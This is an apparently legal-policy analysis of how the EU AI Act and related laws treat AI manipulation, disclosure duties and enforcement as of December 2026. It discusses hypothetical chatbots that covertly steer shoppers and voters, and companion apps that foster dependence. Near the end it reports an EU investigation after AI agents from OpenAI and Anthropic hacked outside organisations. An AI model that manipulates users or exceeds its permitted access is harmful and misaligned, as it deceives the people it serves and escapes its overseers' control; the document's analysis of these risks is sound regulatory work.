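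Bruises and temporary discomfort usually fall below the threshold, while serious injury, self-harm and incitement to crime are above it. Short-lived effects may count if they happen often. The Commission notes that psychological harm may accumulate without being obvious at first, and that addictive design may cause insomnia.

An authority can act before any harm has happened if the harm is reasonably likely, judged by objective criteria, including technical and scientific ones. Causes outside the system don't count against the company if it could neither foresee nor control them. For example, a provider may be unable to predict that a user will become depressed because of events in her private life.

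The Commission adds that a system's opacity or transparency "may affect the conclusion" about causation, but does not say in which direction. An authority that cannot see inside a system might infer the causal link from the company's failure to explain the system, or decide that the link is unproven. The first approach would give companies a reason to explain their systems, whereas the second would reward secrecy. The first also fits better with the rest of the guidelines, which encourage companies to be transparent to avoid the ban. But Article 5 does not shift the burden of proof to the company, so an authority that relied on opacity alone would be taking a legal risk.

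### Who counts as vulnerable

Point (b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It also requires material distortion and significant harm, but does not mention manipulative techniques or the ability to make an informed decision, so an authority has less to prove. According to the European Commission, the people point (b) protects are already less able to make such decisions and to defend themselves.

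The Commission's age-related examples include a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, a game that uses unpredictable rewards to make children play compulsively, and investment scams that exploit older people's reduced cognitive capacity. Disability covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments. People in a specific social or economic situation include those in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities, and may also include migrants and people who are temporarily unemployed or heavily in debt. An algorithm that advertises predatory loans in poor postcodes could therefore break the rule. Targeting people by their brand of phone or how often they travel does not break it, because these are only loosely related to hardship.

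The Commission says loneliness falls outside point (b) because anyone may experience it, so it isn't specific to a social or economic situation. This reading is reasonable, but it excludes what may be the most important weakness for companion apps to exploit. Parliament's amendments widened the list of vulnerabilities, and lawmakers could have added loneliness or emotional distress, but the final list is closed and includes neither.

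Suppose the same companion app makes three lonely people dependent on it. If the user is fifteen, point (b) applies, and the Commission warns about humanlike systems that foster unhealthy attachment in children. If she is forty and in good health, only point (a) can apply, so an authority must show a manipulative or deceptive technique and an impaired ability to decide. If she is eighty, point (b) applies only if the app exploits a weakness that comes with her age. Being old and lonely is not enough, although the Commission mentions that isolation can worsen the manipulation of older people.

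An otherwise healthy adult having a breakdown is in a similar position to the forty-year-old. Her condition may not count as a disability unless it is long-term, although she may be less able to resist manipulation than many people in the listed groups.

### Lawful persuasion

The ban does not cover what the European Commission calls lawful persuasion. The Commission says such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but people are told the AI system's objectives and how it works, are given relevant and accurate information, and can evaluate that information and choose freely. Consent and compliance with other laws are also signs of lawful persuasion. Manipulation, by contrast, is mostly covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even if AI personalises it.

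Two examples concern systems that read people's emotions. One does so openly to improve customer service, which is persuasion. The other does so secretly to raise prices when a customer is most likely to buy, which is manipulation. These are easy to tell apart because they differ both in openness and in whether they help or hurt the customer. A harder case would be a shop that tells customers it raises prices when they seem excited.

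Transparency is a useful legal test because an authority can check whether a company told its users about a sponsor more easily than it can check what went on in their minds. But the experiments give little reason to assume that people who know about an influence can resist it. Even the detailed disclosure that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested left about half of the chatbot's effect, and the warning and labels in the bookshop experiment left most of the effect there.

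So the value of transparency depends on what the company discloses. The Commission asks for the system's objectives, which is closer to disclosing intent than to adding a label, and the evidence for disclosing intent is better, at least in politics. The Commission also accepts that a notice is not always enough, so a chatbot that identifies itself as AI can still fall under the ban if it deceives people and the other conditions hold. Recital 29 supports this, since it covers influence that people notice but cannot resist. Transparency is best understood as evidence in the company's favour, but not a complete defence.

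The opposite case, hidden influence that is good for the person, is also awkward. The Commission imagines a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It says the ban would not apply because the health benefits outweigh any discomfort, which is temporary. Yet subliminal influence is the clearest example of manipulation in the guidelines. The Commission justifies the ban by appealing to autonomy and human dignity, and says AI should not reduce people to "mere tools". But under the harm condition, the Act prohibits a process harm, such as interference with someone's autonomy, only when a serious outcome harm accompanies it or is likely to.

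### A shopping chatbot and a companion app

Suppose a European retailer installed the version of the bookshop chatbot that secretly promotes sponsored books. The retailer would be using an AI system, and the chatbot's instructions would show the objective. The chatbot calls rival books slow because the retailer wants to sell the sponsored ones, which an authority could reasonably regard as deceptive. The technique also works on a substantial number of people, about one in seven shoppers in the experiments. Shoppers could not take the chatbot's motive into account because they did not know why it was unenthusiastic about the other books.

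The case fails the harm requirement because the books cost only a few dollars and someone who buys the wrong one may still enjoy it. A million such sales don't obviously change this. The Commission would weigh the number of people affected as one factor, but it also requires the effect on individuals to be significant in each case.

The result could be different if the same chatbot used the same technique to sell investments, because customers could lose more. In Google DeepMind's experiments, Gemini persuaded many people to move imaginary money from one fund to another. If a real adviser used similar methods to move people's savings into a risky fund that paid it a commission, at least some customers would be reasonably likely to suffer significant financial harm.

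The guidelines describe two versions of the companion app. The first uses humanlike features and emotional cues to make users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicide. The Commission gives it as an example of psychological harm under point (a). The second is also humanlike and also makes users more engaged, so a user might not be able to tell the two apart in her first week. It is outside the ban because it does not manipulate users in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment.

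The farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied are some evidence of a manipulative technique. But they delayed people by less than a minute on average, which is too little to count as a material distortion. An authority would have to show that such tactics change habits, so that some users spend hours on the app instead of sleeping or seeing friends.

It would then have to show that the app contributed to the harm. Lonely people are more likely to use companion apps, so a high rate of distress among heavy users proves little, and the company could argue that the distress had causes outside its control. The best evidence would come from the company's own tests. If users randomly given a clingier version of the app slept less or reported more distress, the link would be much more than plausible, and the company could hardly deny having foreseen the harm. The company would also struggle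 to argue that such tactics are unavoidable, since the wellness app Flourish doesn't use them.

| Condition | Shopping chatbot that hides its sponsors | Companion app that fosters dependence |
|---|---|---|
| On the market or in use | Met | Met |
| Technique | Probably met, because the chatbot conceals why it criticises other products | Probably met if the app uses guilt or similar pressure, but not by a humanlike manner alone |
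| Material distortion | Probably met | Met only if the app changes habits, not just the length of a goodbye |
| Significant harm and its cause | **Decisive:** not met for a cheap book, possibly met for an investment | **Decisive:** the harm can be grave, but an authority must link it to the app |

### Is the ban too vague?

Critics can fairly complain that companies face very large fines under a rule whose main terms the Act leaves undefined. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the threshold for the ban high and some of its elements highly subjective. It singles out the Commission's view that subliminal techniques include those that influence how people form values and opinions, which would be hard to apply in practice. The Commission's guidelines clarify some of the terms, but they stretch "subliminal" well beyond its usual meaning, and companies can't rely on them in court as they could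 on the Act itself.

Defenders of broad terms usually reply that a list of forbidden tricks would soon be out of date. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also relies on broad terms, and two decades of guidance and judgments have given them a reasonably settled meaning. That is a good argument for the long run, but until the Act's terms are similarly settled, uncertainty may deter careful companies from harmless uses while doing little to deter reckless ones. Points (a) and (b) also lack the directive's blacklist of practices that are always unfair, which gives companies some certainty.

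Another objection is that subliminal techniques may hardly work. Much of their reputation comes from a 1957 claim by the market researcher James Vicary that he had increased sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola by flashing messages during a film. He later conceded that he had too little data for the result to mean anything. Later laboratory studies found some effects, but they tended to be small and to depend on an existing desire, such as thirst. Newell and Shanks, who questioned the experiment with nylon stockings, think that researchers have exaggerated unconscious influences on decisions more generally.

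This was a serious weakness in the 2021 draft, whose general ban covered only subliminal techniques. It matters much less now. Banning flashed images does little harm if they don't affect anyone, and the Commission expects brain-computer interfaces and virtual reality to make subliminal influence more effective. The practical risk is that officials might look mainly for hidden images and overlook visible sentences, which experiments have found can shift people's choices without their noticing.

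### Is it too narrow?

The harm threshold has attracted more substantial criticism. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticized the 2021 draft because harm can accumulate without any single event being serious enough to trigger the ban. The final text raised the threshold further. The objection applies to people like Anna, who loses an hour's sleep to her feed most nights. This might harm her considerably over a year, even though no single night does.

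The Commission's guidelines address part of this objection by counting cumulative effects and short-lived effects that occur often. An authority could therefore add up the effects of Anna's nights, but it apparently cannot add up small harms to different people. If a chatbot costs ten million customers two euros each, the total is €20 million, but no customer has suffered significant harm. The Commission says that broader societal harms may compound individual ones, but individual harm is still required.

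Political influence is even harder to fit into the ban. If a general-purpose assistant secretly turned 1% of its users against a candidate, it might decide a close election without injuring any of those voters or making them poorer or ill. Many people would regard this as a clear case of manipulation, but it may well fall outside the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum makes a related point about data protection law, where political targeting could have a "significant effect" on citizens without causing them significant harm. The ban would cover a chatbot that incited violence, and other EU rules on political advertising may apply to a campaign.

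Violations are also hard to prove. An authority needs evidence about the system's technique, its effect on people's decisions and the resulting harm, and the company holds most of it. The Commission's lenient standard of causation helps, because an authority can rely on evidence about groups and does not have to explain any one person's decision. But it helps least with rare and severe harms. If a chatbot contributes to one suicide among hundreds of thousands of users, no experiment will detect it, and there will almost always be other possible explanations for the death. The best evidence may then be the chatbot's messages, so it would be easier to act against a chatbot that urged a user to harm herself than against one that slowly became the only thing she cared about.

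### The case for a narrow ban

The European Commission argues that the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and lead to the highest fines. A ban is also stricter than the Act's other rules, which let a high-risk system stay on the market if its provider meets the required duties. Point (a) has no general exception for manipulative systems whose benefits exceed their harms, so with a lower threshold it might ban a fitness app that uses a little guilt to get people out of bed, or much ordinary advertising.

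A narrow ban is also easier to defend if other laws deal with lesser harms. The most important of these laws is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which has no threshold of significant harm and applies whether or not a business uses AI. It prohibits any misleading or aggressive practice that is likely to make the average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if the way a business presents it distorts the decision. The bookshop chatbot is therefore much more likely to breach the directive than the AI Act.

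The directive may also cover more of what happens in feeds and companion apps than its name suggests. The Commission's 2021 guidance says that it protects people's decisions to keep using a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. Anna's late-night use could therefore be covered without anyone having to show that it damaged her health. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act also bans deceptive and manipulative interface designs on online platforms, and data protection law requires companies to use personal data fairly.

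This reply is convincing for shopping, where consumer law was written to address most of the harms below the AI Act's threshold. It is less convincing elsewhere, because the directive protects people only as consumers dealing with businesses. It does little for a voter misled by a campaign's chatbot. The AI Act protects people in every part of life, but only from significant harm. Both laws can therefore miss influence that is neither commercial nor seriously harmful to any one person, and hidden political persuasion is the clearest example.

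The overlap can also lead to circular reasoning. The Commission treats compliance with consumer and data protection law as a sign that a practice is lawful persuasion. But consumer law applies a test very similar to the AI Act's, which is whether the practice distorts people's decisions. If no authority has examined a company's system under either law, the company can't show that it complies with one by citing its compliance with the other.

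### Two new bans and the unrevised guidelines

The 2026 amendments left points (a) and (b) unchanged and added two prohibitions, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026 and carry the same maximum fine as the ban on manipulation (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

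Lawmakers wrote these bans very differently. Each covers a specific output, and an authority does not have to prove that anyone's decision was distorted or that significant harm followed. Under the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A similar rule for companion apps might prohibit systems that foreseeably put pressure on users who try to leave, unless the provider had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. An auditor could test for that in an afternoon. The drawback is that companies could switch to a tactic the rule didn't name.

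The Commission promised to review its guidelines regularly, but it does not appear to have revised them. Its download page, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), lists the February 2025 text and its translations but no later version. The translations date from July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that the guidelines do not cover the two new bans. The Commission has drafted separate guidelines for those bans, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

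The interpretation of points (a) and (b) therefore predates nearly all the 2025 and 2026 experiments on AI persuasion and disclosure. A revision could reflect the finding that disclosing a system's aim works better than labelling it as AI. The current guidelines also give no examples of chatbots that favour sponsors, and a revision could add some. A leaked EU draft may also lead to more specific rules. It would ban ten manipulative design practices by name, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026).

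## What EU law obliges companies to tell the person affected

A company whose AI system falls outside the ban on harmful manipulation may still have to tell people something about the system that influences them. These duties come from the AI Act, data protection law, platform law, consumer law and a regulation on political advertising. Most require the company to disclose either that a system is AI or how it selected its output, but few require it to disclose what the system is meant to make people do.

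### Article 50: identity and origin

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers of chatbots must make sure people are told that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, limit that exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". Providers of chatbots open to the general public can't use the exception, because it may be less obvious to children and other vulnerable people that they are dealing with AI. Providers also can't hide the notice in the terms and conditions or rely on a vague word such as "assistant".

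One prominent notice before the conversation is usually enough. The Commission expects repeated reminders in riskier settings, such as companion apps, financial or health advice, and conversations with people in distress. The duty does not cover recommender systems, such as those that select posts for a feed, because people do not exchange messages with them.

Companies and other professional users who publish deepfakes must label them. A deepfake is an image, recording or video, generated or altered by AI, that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission includes people who do not exist but plausibly could, so a realistic invented influencer testing a product needs a label. So does an AI-generated photograph that makes a product look better than it is. The duty applies even if the company didn't mean to deceive anyone. Works that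 are evidently artistic or satirical need a label too, but it must not spoil the work. Private individuals who post deepfakes for personal reasons are exempt.

AI-written text needs a visible label only if someone publishes it to inform the public about a matter of public interest. Even then, the publisher can omit the label if a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. A chatbot's answer to a single user does not count as published, whatever its subject. Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews are public, but the quality of a camera is probably not a matter of public interest.

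Providers must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Software can detect these marks, but people may not notice them. Providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Finally, whoever uses an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it. The Act defines these as systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. A company that sold a headset like the one Wei and colleagues used, which passed people's heart rate and pupil size to a chatbot, would have to tell users that a system was reading their emotions. The AI Act would not require the company to add that the chatbot used the readings to win arguments. The definition does not cover an app that infers loneliness from the words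 a user types.

A company that breaks any of these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A system that follows them can still be unlawful, because the ban on manipulation also applies.

The European Commission expects the duties to reduce deception, impersonation and "manipulation at scale". They are best suited to impersonation, because a person who thinks she is talking to her bank manager learns from the notice that she is talking to an AI system. They are much less useful against persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an AI label and found that it did not reduce persuasion.

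The guidelines add one requirement for AI agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things, which must disclose on whose behalf they are acting as well as that they are AI. A court might not accept this reading, because Article 50 itself mentions only telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. The rule could also leave a conflict of interest undisclosed. For example, an agent that shops for Maria could truthfully tell a seller that it acts for her, even if a retailer pays the agent's maker a commission on whatever she buys.

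### Which influencing systems are high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk. The two most relevant to influence are emotion recognition and systems intended to influence how people vote or the outcome of an election or referendum. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere.

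The election entry excludes systems whose output voters do not encounter directly, such as tools for organising a campaign's logistics. The entry also depends on the provider's intention, and the only test, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), is whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use.

European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) analyses how the draft applies this test to elections. It counts three kinds of system as high-risk:

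- chatbots that political actors use to win support for a candidate or policy
- software that targets and delivers political advertisements
- voter advice tools that match people's answers to parties

It doesn't matter whether the system works, or whether a party, an agency or an advocacy group uses it. General recommender systems are excluded, although according to the draft they can influence political opinions. General-purpose chatbots are excluded if they have sufficient safeguards, for example if they offer only neutral facts about the election or refuse to give voting advice. A general chatbot without such safeguards may be high-risk, but European Partnership for Democracy complains that the draft is unclear about this. The organisation also wants the final guidelines, due by the end of 2026, to cover recommender systems that a company has specifically tuned to promote or suppress electoral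 content.

The test of intention works well for a campaign that openly builds a persuasive chatbot. It is weaker against hidden influence, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A company that secretly slants its assistant is unlikely to describe the slant there. An authority could still use the hidden instruction as evidence of the real purpose, but would first have to find it.

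### Article 86: an explanation of someone else's decision

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but only of a decision that an organisation has taken about them. They must ask the deployer, which is the organisation using the system, and not the company that built it. Several conditions apply:

- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than a safety component of critical infrastructure.
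- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

A rejected job applicant can easily meet these conditions. An employer turned her down partly because of software that ranked the candidates, and she lost the chance of a job. Maria, who bought a sponsored book on a chatbot's advice, doesn't meet them. She made the choice herself, so the retailer has no decision about her to explain, and its chatbot isn't high-risk.

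It doesn't help Anna to argue that a platform takes a decision about her each time it puts another post about a house fire at the top of her feed, though that is a reasonable use of the word "decision". Her feed is not high-risk, and no single post affects her as a refused loan would. The combined effect of thousands of selections keeps her awake.

Adding feeds and shopping chatbots to Annex III would not solve this problem. A campaign's chatbot is already on the list, and voting is a serious matter, but the voter, not the campaign, decides how to vote. She therefore has no right under Article 86 to learn how the chatbot influenced her.

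Article 86 can help when a company influences someone and also takes a decision about her. Suppose an insurer's video assistant analyses a customer's face, infers that she is anxious and quotes her a higher premium. The Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, the price is the insurer's decision, and the difference may be large enough to affect her significantly. She could demand an explanation of the price, but the right would not cover why she accepted it.

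### What the new dates mean for Article 86

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as toys and medical devices. Article 86 concerns only Annex III, so the later date does not affect it.

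The effect of the earlier date is less clear. The amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the right exists only for high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections.

A person seeking an explanation could argue that Annex III already lists the systems, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 by name if they had wanted to delay it. The deployer could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rule applies. The deployer's argument seems somewhat stronger, so it is safer to assume that nobody can enforce the right to an explanation before December 2027.

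Even after that, older systems may be exempt. Under Article 111, the Act will apply to the operators of high-risk systems launched before the new date only if the design later changes significantly. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's amendment extends this exemption to new copies of an unchanged model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Chatbots will probably benefit less from the exemption than most products, because companies change them so often.

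The delay also matters for elections. France is due to elect a president in April 2027, before the high-risk rules apply to campaign chatbots.

### The GDPR and the unexplained credit score

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The most important of these other laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has no comparable delay. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them.

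The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in case C-203/22 in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the firm Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found it inadequate. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

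If the firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

The ruling strengthens people's right to an explanation of a system's output, but not of how the system influenced them. It also applies only to decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. EU data protection authorities have said that targeted advertising usually has no such effect, though it may if it exploits a known vulnerability. A plausible example is an advertisement for an expensive loan aimed at someone the advertiser knows is in debt.

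An earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA could help Maria only if a court extended it considerably. In that ruling, the Court treated a credit score as a decision in itself because lenders relied on it so heavily. By analogy, a recommendation might count as a decision if shoppers nearly always followed it. That would extend the ruling because the lenders were deciding about someone else, while Maria was deciding for herself.

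The GDPR gives everyone more limited rights. Anna can obtain the personal data a platform holds about her, including the interests it has inferred, and the platform must tell her why it uses that data. The answer "to personalise your feed" may be enough, even though it leaves out that the feed's model learned to keep her awake.

### Feeds and political advertisements

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms must identify the most important criteria and give reasons for their relative importance, but they need not publish exact weights. All users get the same text, so Anna can learn from it why the feed favours posts that hold people's attention, but not why a particular fire appeared in hers.

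Very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. That version may be more useful to Anna than the explanation, because she can use it as the second feed in the coin-toss test of her sleep.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces, but the ban doesn't apply to practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, and it gives users no right to an explanation. Article 26 requires platforms to label each advertisement and tell the user who paid for it and the main reasons they were shown it.

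Political advertising has stricter rules under Regulation (EU) 2024/900, most of which have applied since October 2025. Each advertisement must carry a label naming its sponsor, the election or other vote it concerns, and whether the advertiser targeted it. A notice must also state how much was spent and where the money came from. If the advertiser used personal data for targeting, people must be able to find out which groups the advertiser targeted, what kinds of data it used, the logic and main parameters of the targeting, and whether it used AI. Such targeting requires the person's explicit consent, and the advertiser may not profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions.

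The political advertising regulation applies alongside the AI Act's high-risk rules, as Recital 62 of the Act confirms. It defines advertising broadly enough to cover messages from a party's chatbot, although it is unclear how a label designed for a finished advertisement would work in a long conversation. A hidden campaign like the one Velez and colleagues ran for and against basic income might not be covered, because the regulation applies to messages designed to influence a vote or a legislative process, and neither may exist when an assistant starts influencing people's opinions.

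### What four people can find out

Suppose four people in the EU ask in December 2026 what influenced them. Maria bought a sponsored book through a retailer's own chatbot, Anna stayed up scrolling through her feed on a very large platform, a voter talked to a party's chatbot after clicking on a targeted advertisement, and a lonely adult stayed on a companion app after saying goodbye.

| Person | What the company owes her | Rule | What it explains |
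|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper | Notice that the chatbot is AI | AI Act, Article 50 | Neither |
| | Disclosure that someone paid for a book's placement | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Part of the output |
| Feed user | Main ranking parameters | Digital Services Act, Article 27 | The output, in general terms |
| | A feed without profiling | Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Neither, but it allows a comparison |
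| Voter | Notice that the chatbot is AI | AI Act, Article 50 | Neither |
| | Sponsor, vote concerned and targeting logic | Regulation 2024/900 | The output, meaning why she saw the advertisement |
| Companion-app user | Notice that the companion is AI, with reminders | AI Act, Article 50 | Neither |
| | Main features of the service before she subscribes | Consumer Rights Directive | Neither |

Maria's second entry depends on who benefits. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive always prohibits hiding paid placement in the results of a product search, and a question typed to a chatbot probably counts as a search. If no publisher paid and the retailer earned more on certain books, she would have to rely on the directive's general rule against misleading omissions, which is harder to apply. The Digital Services Act does not entitle her to ranking information, because a shop selling only its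 own goods is not an online platform.

The voter can learn the most about an aim, since she can find out who paid and which election they hoped to influence. The companion-app user learns the least, because the law requires her app to remind her that it isn't human, which she almost certainly knows, but does not clearly require it to tell her that the company trained it to prolong conversations.

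No entry in the table explains the influence itself. Companies cannot know what each person would have done without it, so it would be unreasonable to demand such an explanation from them, but they do know their own aims.

### Should companies have to disclose their aims?

A general duty of intent disclosure would require companies to state their systems' aims. The bookshop's chatbot might say: "Publishers pay us to promote some of these books. I may describe other books less favourably." EU law already requires similar disclosure for advertisements, and the Commission treats openness about a system's objectives as a sign of lawful persuasion. The new duty would extend disclosure to conversations and recommendations that do not look like advertising.

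The experiments moderately support the proposal, more in politics than in shopping, but nobody has tested a legal notice that people see every day.

Trade secrecy is a weak reason for a company to withhold a short statement of its aims. A retailer can say that it promotes certain books without revealing its contracts or its chatbot's full instructions, and X has published much more than that about its ranking. Where a company has a real secret to protect, the procedure in C-203/22 offers a model, with the authority seeing the details and the public seeing a summary.

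Information overload is a more serious concern. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness" in its guidelines on Article 50, and nearly every commercial service wants its users to buy something or come back. If all of them had to say so, people would soon dismiss the notices as they dismiss requests to accept cookies. The duty should therefore apply only when the company has an aim that the user could not easily guess and that could conflict with what she has asked for. A shop would not need to announce on its website that it sells things, but a company would have to reveal that its shopping assistant criticises books it isn't paid to promote. The statement could replace a bare AI notice, so that people would not have an extra notice to read.

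A false statement of aims is easier to prove than manipulation. This matters because the hardest objection to the duty is that dishonest companies will lie and gain an advantage over honest ones. An authority can compare a company's statement with the system's instructions, the goals the company set in training and the system's behaviour in tests, and does not have to show that anyone changed their mind or suffered significant harm. The duty could therefore help against covert steering even if few users read the notices.

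A statement of purpose works less well when nobody chose the aim. OpenAI could have stated in good faith that it discouraged flattery while an update was making ChatGPT more sycophantic. To cover such cases, companies would have to disclose what behaviour their training rewards and correct the statement when tests show that the system behaves differently. For example, an auditor could check a company's statement that it trains an AI companion partly on whether people keep talking.

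A strict duty can also drive companies out of a market. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU in 2025, complaining that the new regulation was unworkable. This spared voters some unwanted advertisements, but it also deprived small parties of a cheap way to reach them. Requiring only a sentence or two about sponsors and aims would cost companies much less than the regulation's notices and records.

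The case is strongest for chatbots that promote products or political causes, because their operators know the aim and users have a clear reason to discount what they hear. For feeds and companion apps, letting users choose settings or limiting how the product is designed may do more than another notice. Under Article 112, the Commission must report by 2 August 2028 on whether to change the list of systems that need additional transparency under Article 50. It could use that early opportunity to propose such a duty.

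## Supervision and cases since the ban took effect

EU lawmakers may one day require companies to state their systems' aims. For now, authorities have to rely on the ban on harmful manipulation, existing disclosure duties and older laws not written with AI in mind.

### Who enforces the ban, and since when

Companies have had to obey the ban since 2 February 2025. At first no authority could fine them under the AI Act, although the Commission's guidelines said people could already rely on the ban in national courts. The rules on fines took effect on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to name their supervisors. Most of the Act's investigative powers, and the right to lodge a complaint, took effect only on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports the Commission's announcement that enforcement of the prohibitions would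 begin on that day. The ban did not change, so manipulation from before August 2026 may still be punishable.

Denmark passed its law implementing the AI Act on 8 May 2025, before any other member state, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) supervises both parts of the manipulation ban.

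*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, also moved supervision of many of the most widely used AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for two groups of systems. The first is systems whose maker also developed the general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) they run on. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The table applies these rules to some typical cases.

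| System | Who enforces the ban | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A retailer's shopping chatbot, built on another company's model | National authority | Different companies made the model and the system |
| A companion app built on another company's model | National authority | Same reason |
| A companion app built on its maker's own general-purpose model | AI Office | One company made both |
| The feed of a very large platform | AI Office | The system is part of the platform |
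| ChatGPT | AI Office | OpenAI made both, and ChatGPT is a designated search engine |
| A talking toy, even with its maker's own model | National authority | EU product safety law covers toys |

Two companion apps that use identical tactics may therefore fall under different authorities because of a technical choice their users can't see. The AI Office is also responsible only for the maker and companies in the same group. If an unrelated retailer uses OpenAI's system to mislead its customers, the retailer's national authority is still responsible for supervising it.

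### What investigators can demand

The AI Office can order a company to give access to its system, explain it and preserve documents. The Office can also inspect the company's premises in the EU and question its staff. If the company does not comply with an order, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which become binding if the Office accepts them.

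These powers go much further than anything Maria or Anna could use to find out what influenced them. An authority could obtain the records of a company's experiments on its users, which would probably be the best evidence in a manipulation case.

A national authority that suspects a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office must answer within four months. According to the amendment's preamble, officials may use information they obtained under the Digital Services Act in an AI Act case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. Without the company's agreement, a platform's internal study of addictive design could be in the Commission's files but unavailable for a manipulation case. The AI Office could presumably demand the study again under its own powers, but it would have to know what to ask for.

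### No published case so far

A search on 5 December 2026 found no published decision, complaint or formal investigation under either part of the manipulation ban.

The nearest thing to a case comes from Denmark. In September, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced that the agency had completed its first inspections of prohibited AI practices, in telemarketing among other sectors. The telemarketing inspections may not have concerned manipulation. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* states that the agency also supervises several other bans, including the one on emotion recognition at work. The Commission's guidelines give a call centre that tracks its employees' emotions as an example of that practice.

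The AI Office's first known enforcement concerns a danger other than manipulation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies but confirmed that the Office had requested information about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

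The simplest explanation for the lack of manipulation cases is that little time has passed. An investigation opened in August 2026 would be four months old, and cases under comparable EU laws have often taken years. Staff are also scarce. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers began. The Office was due to gain another 38, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026), but they must also watch for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

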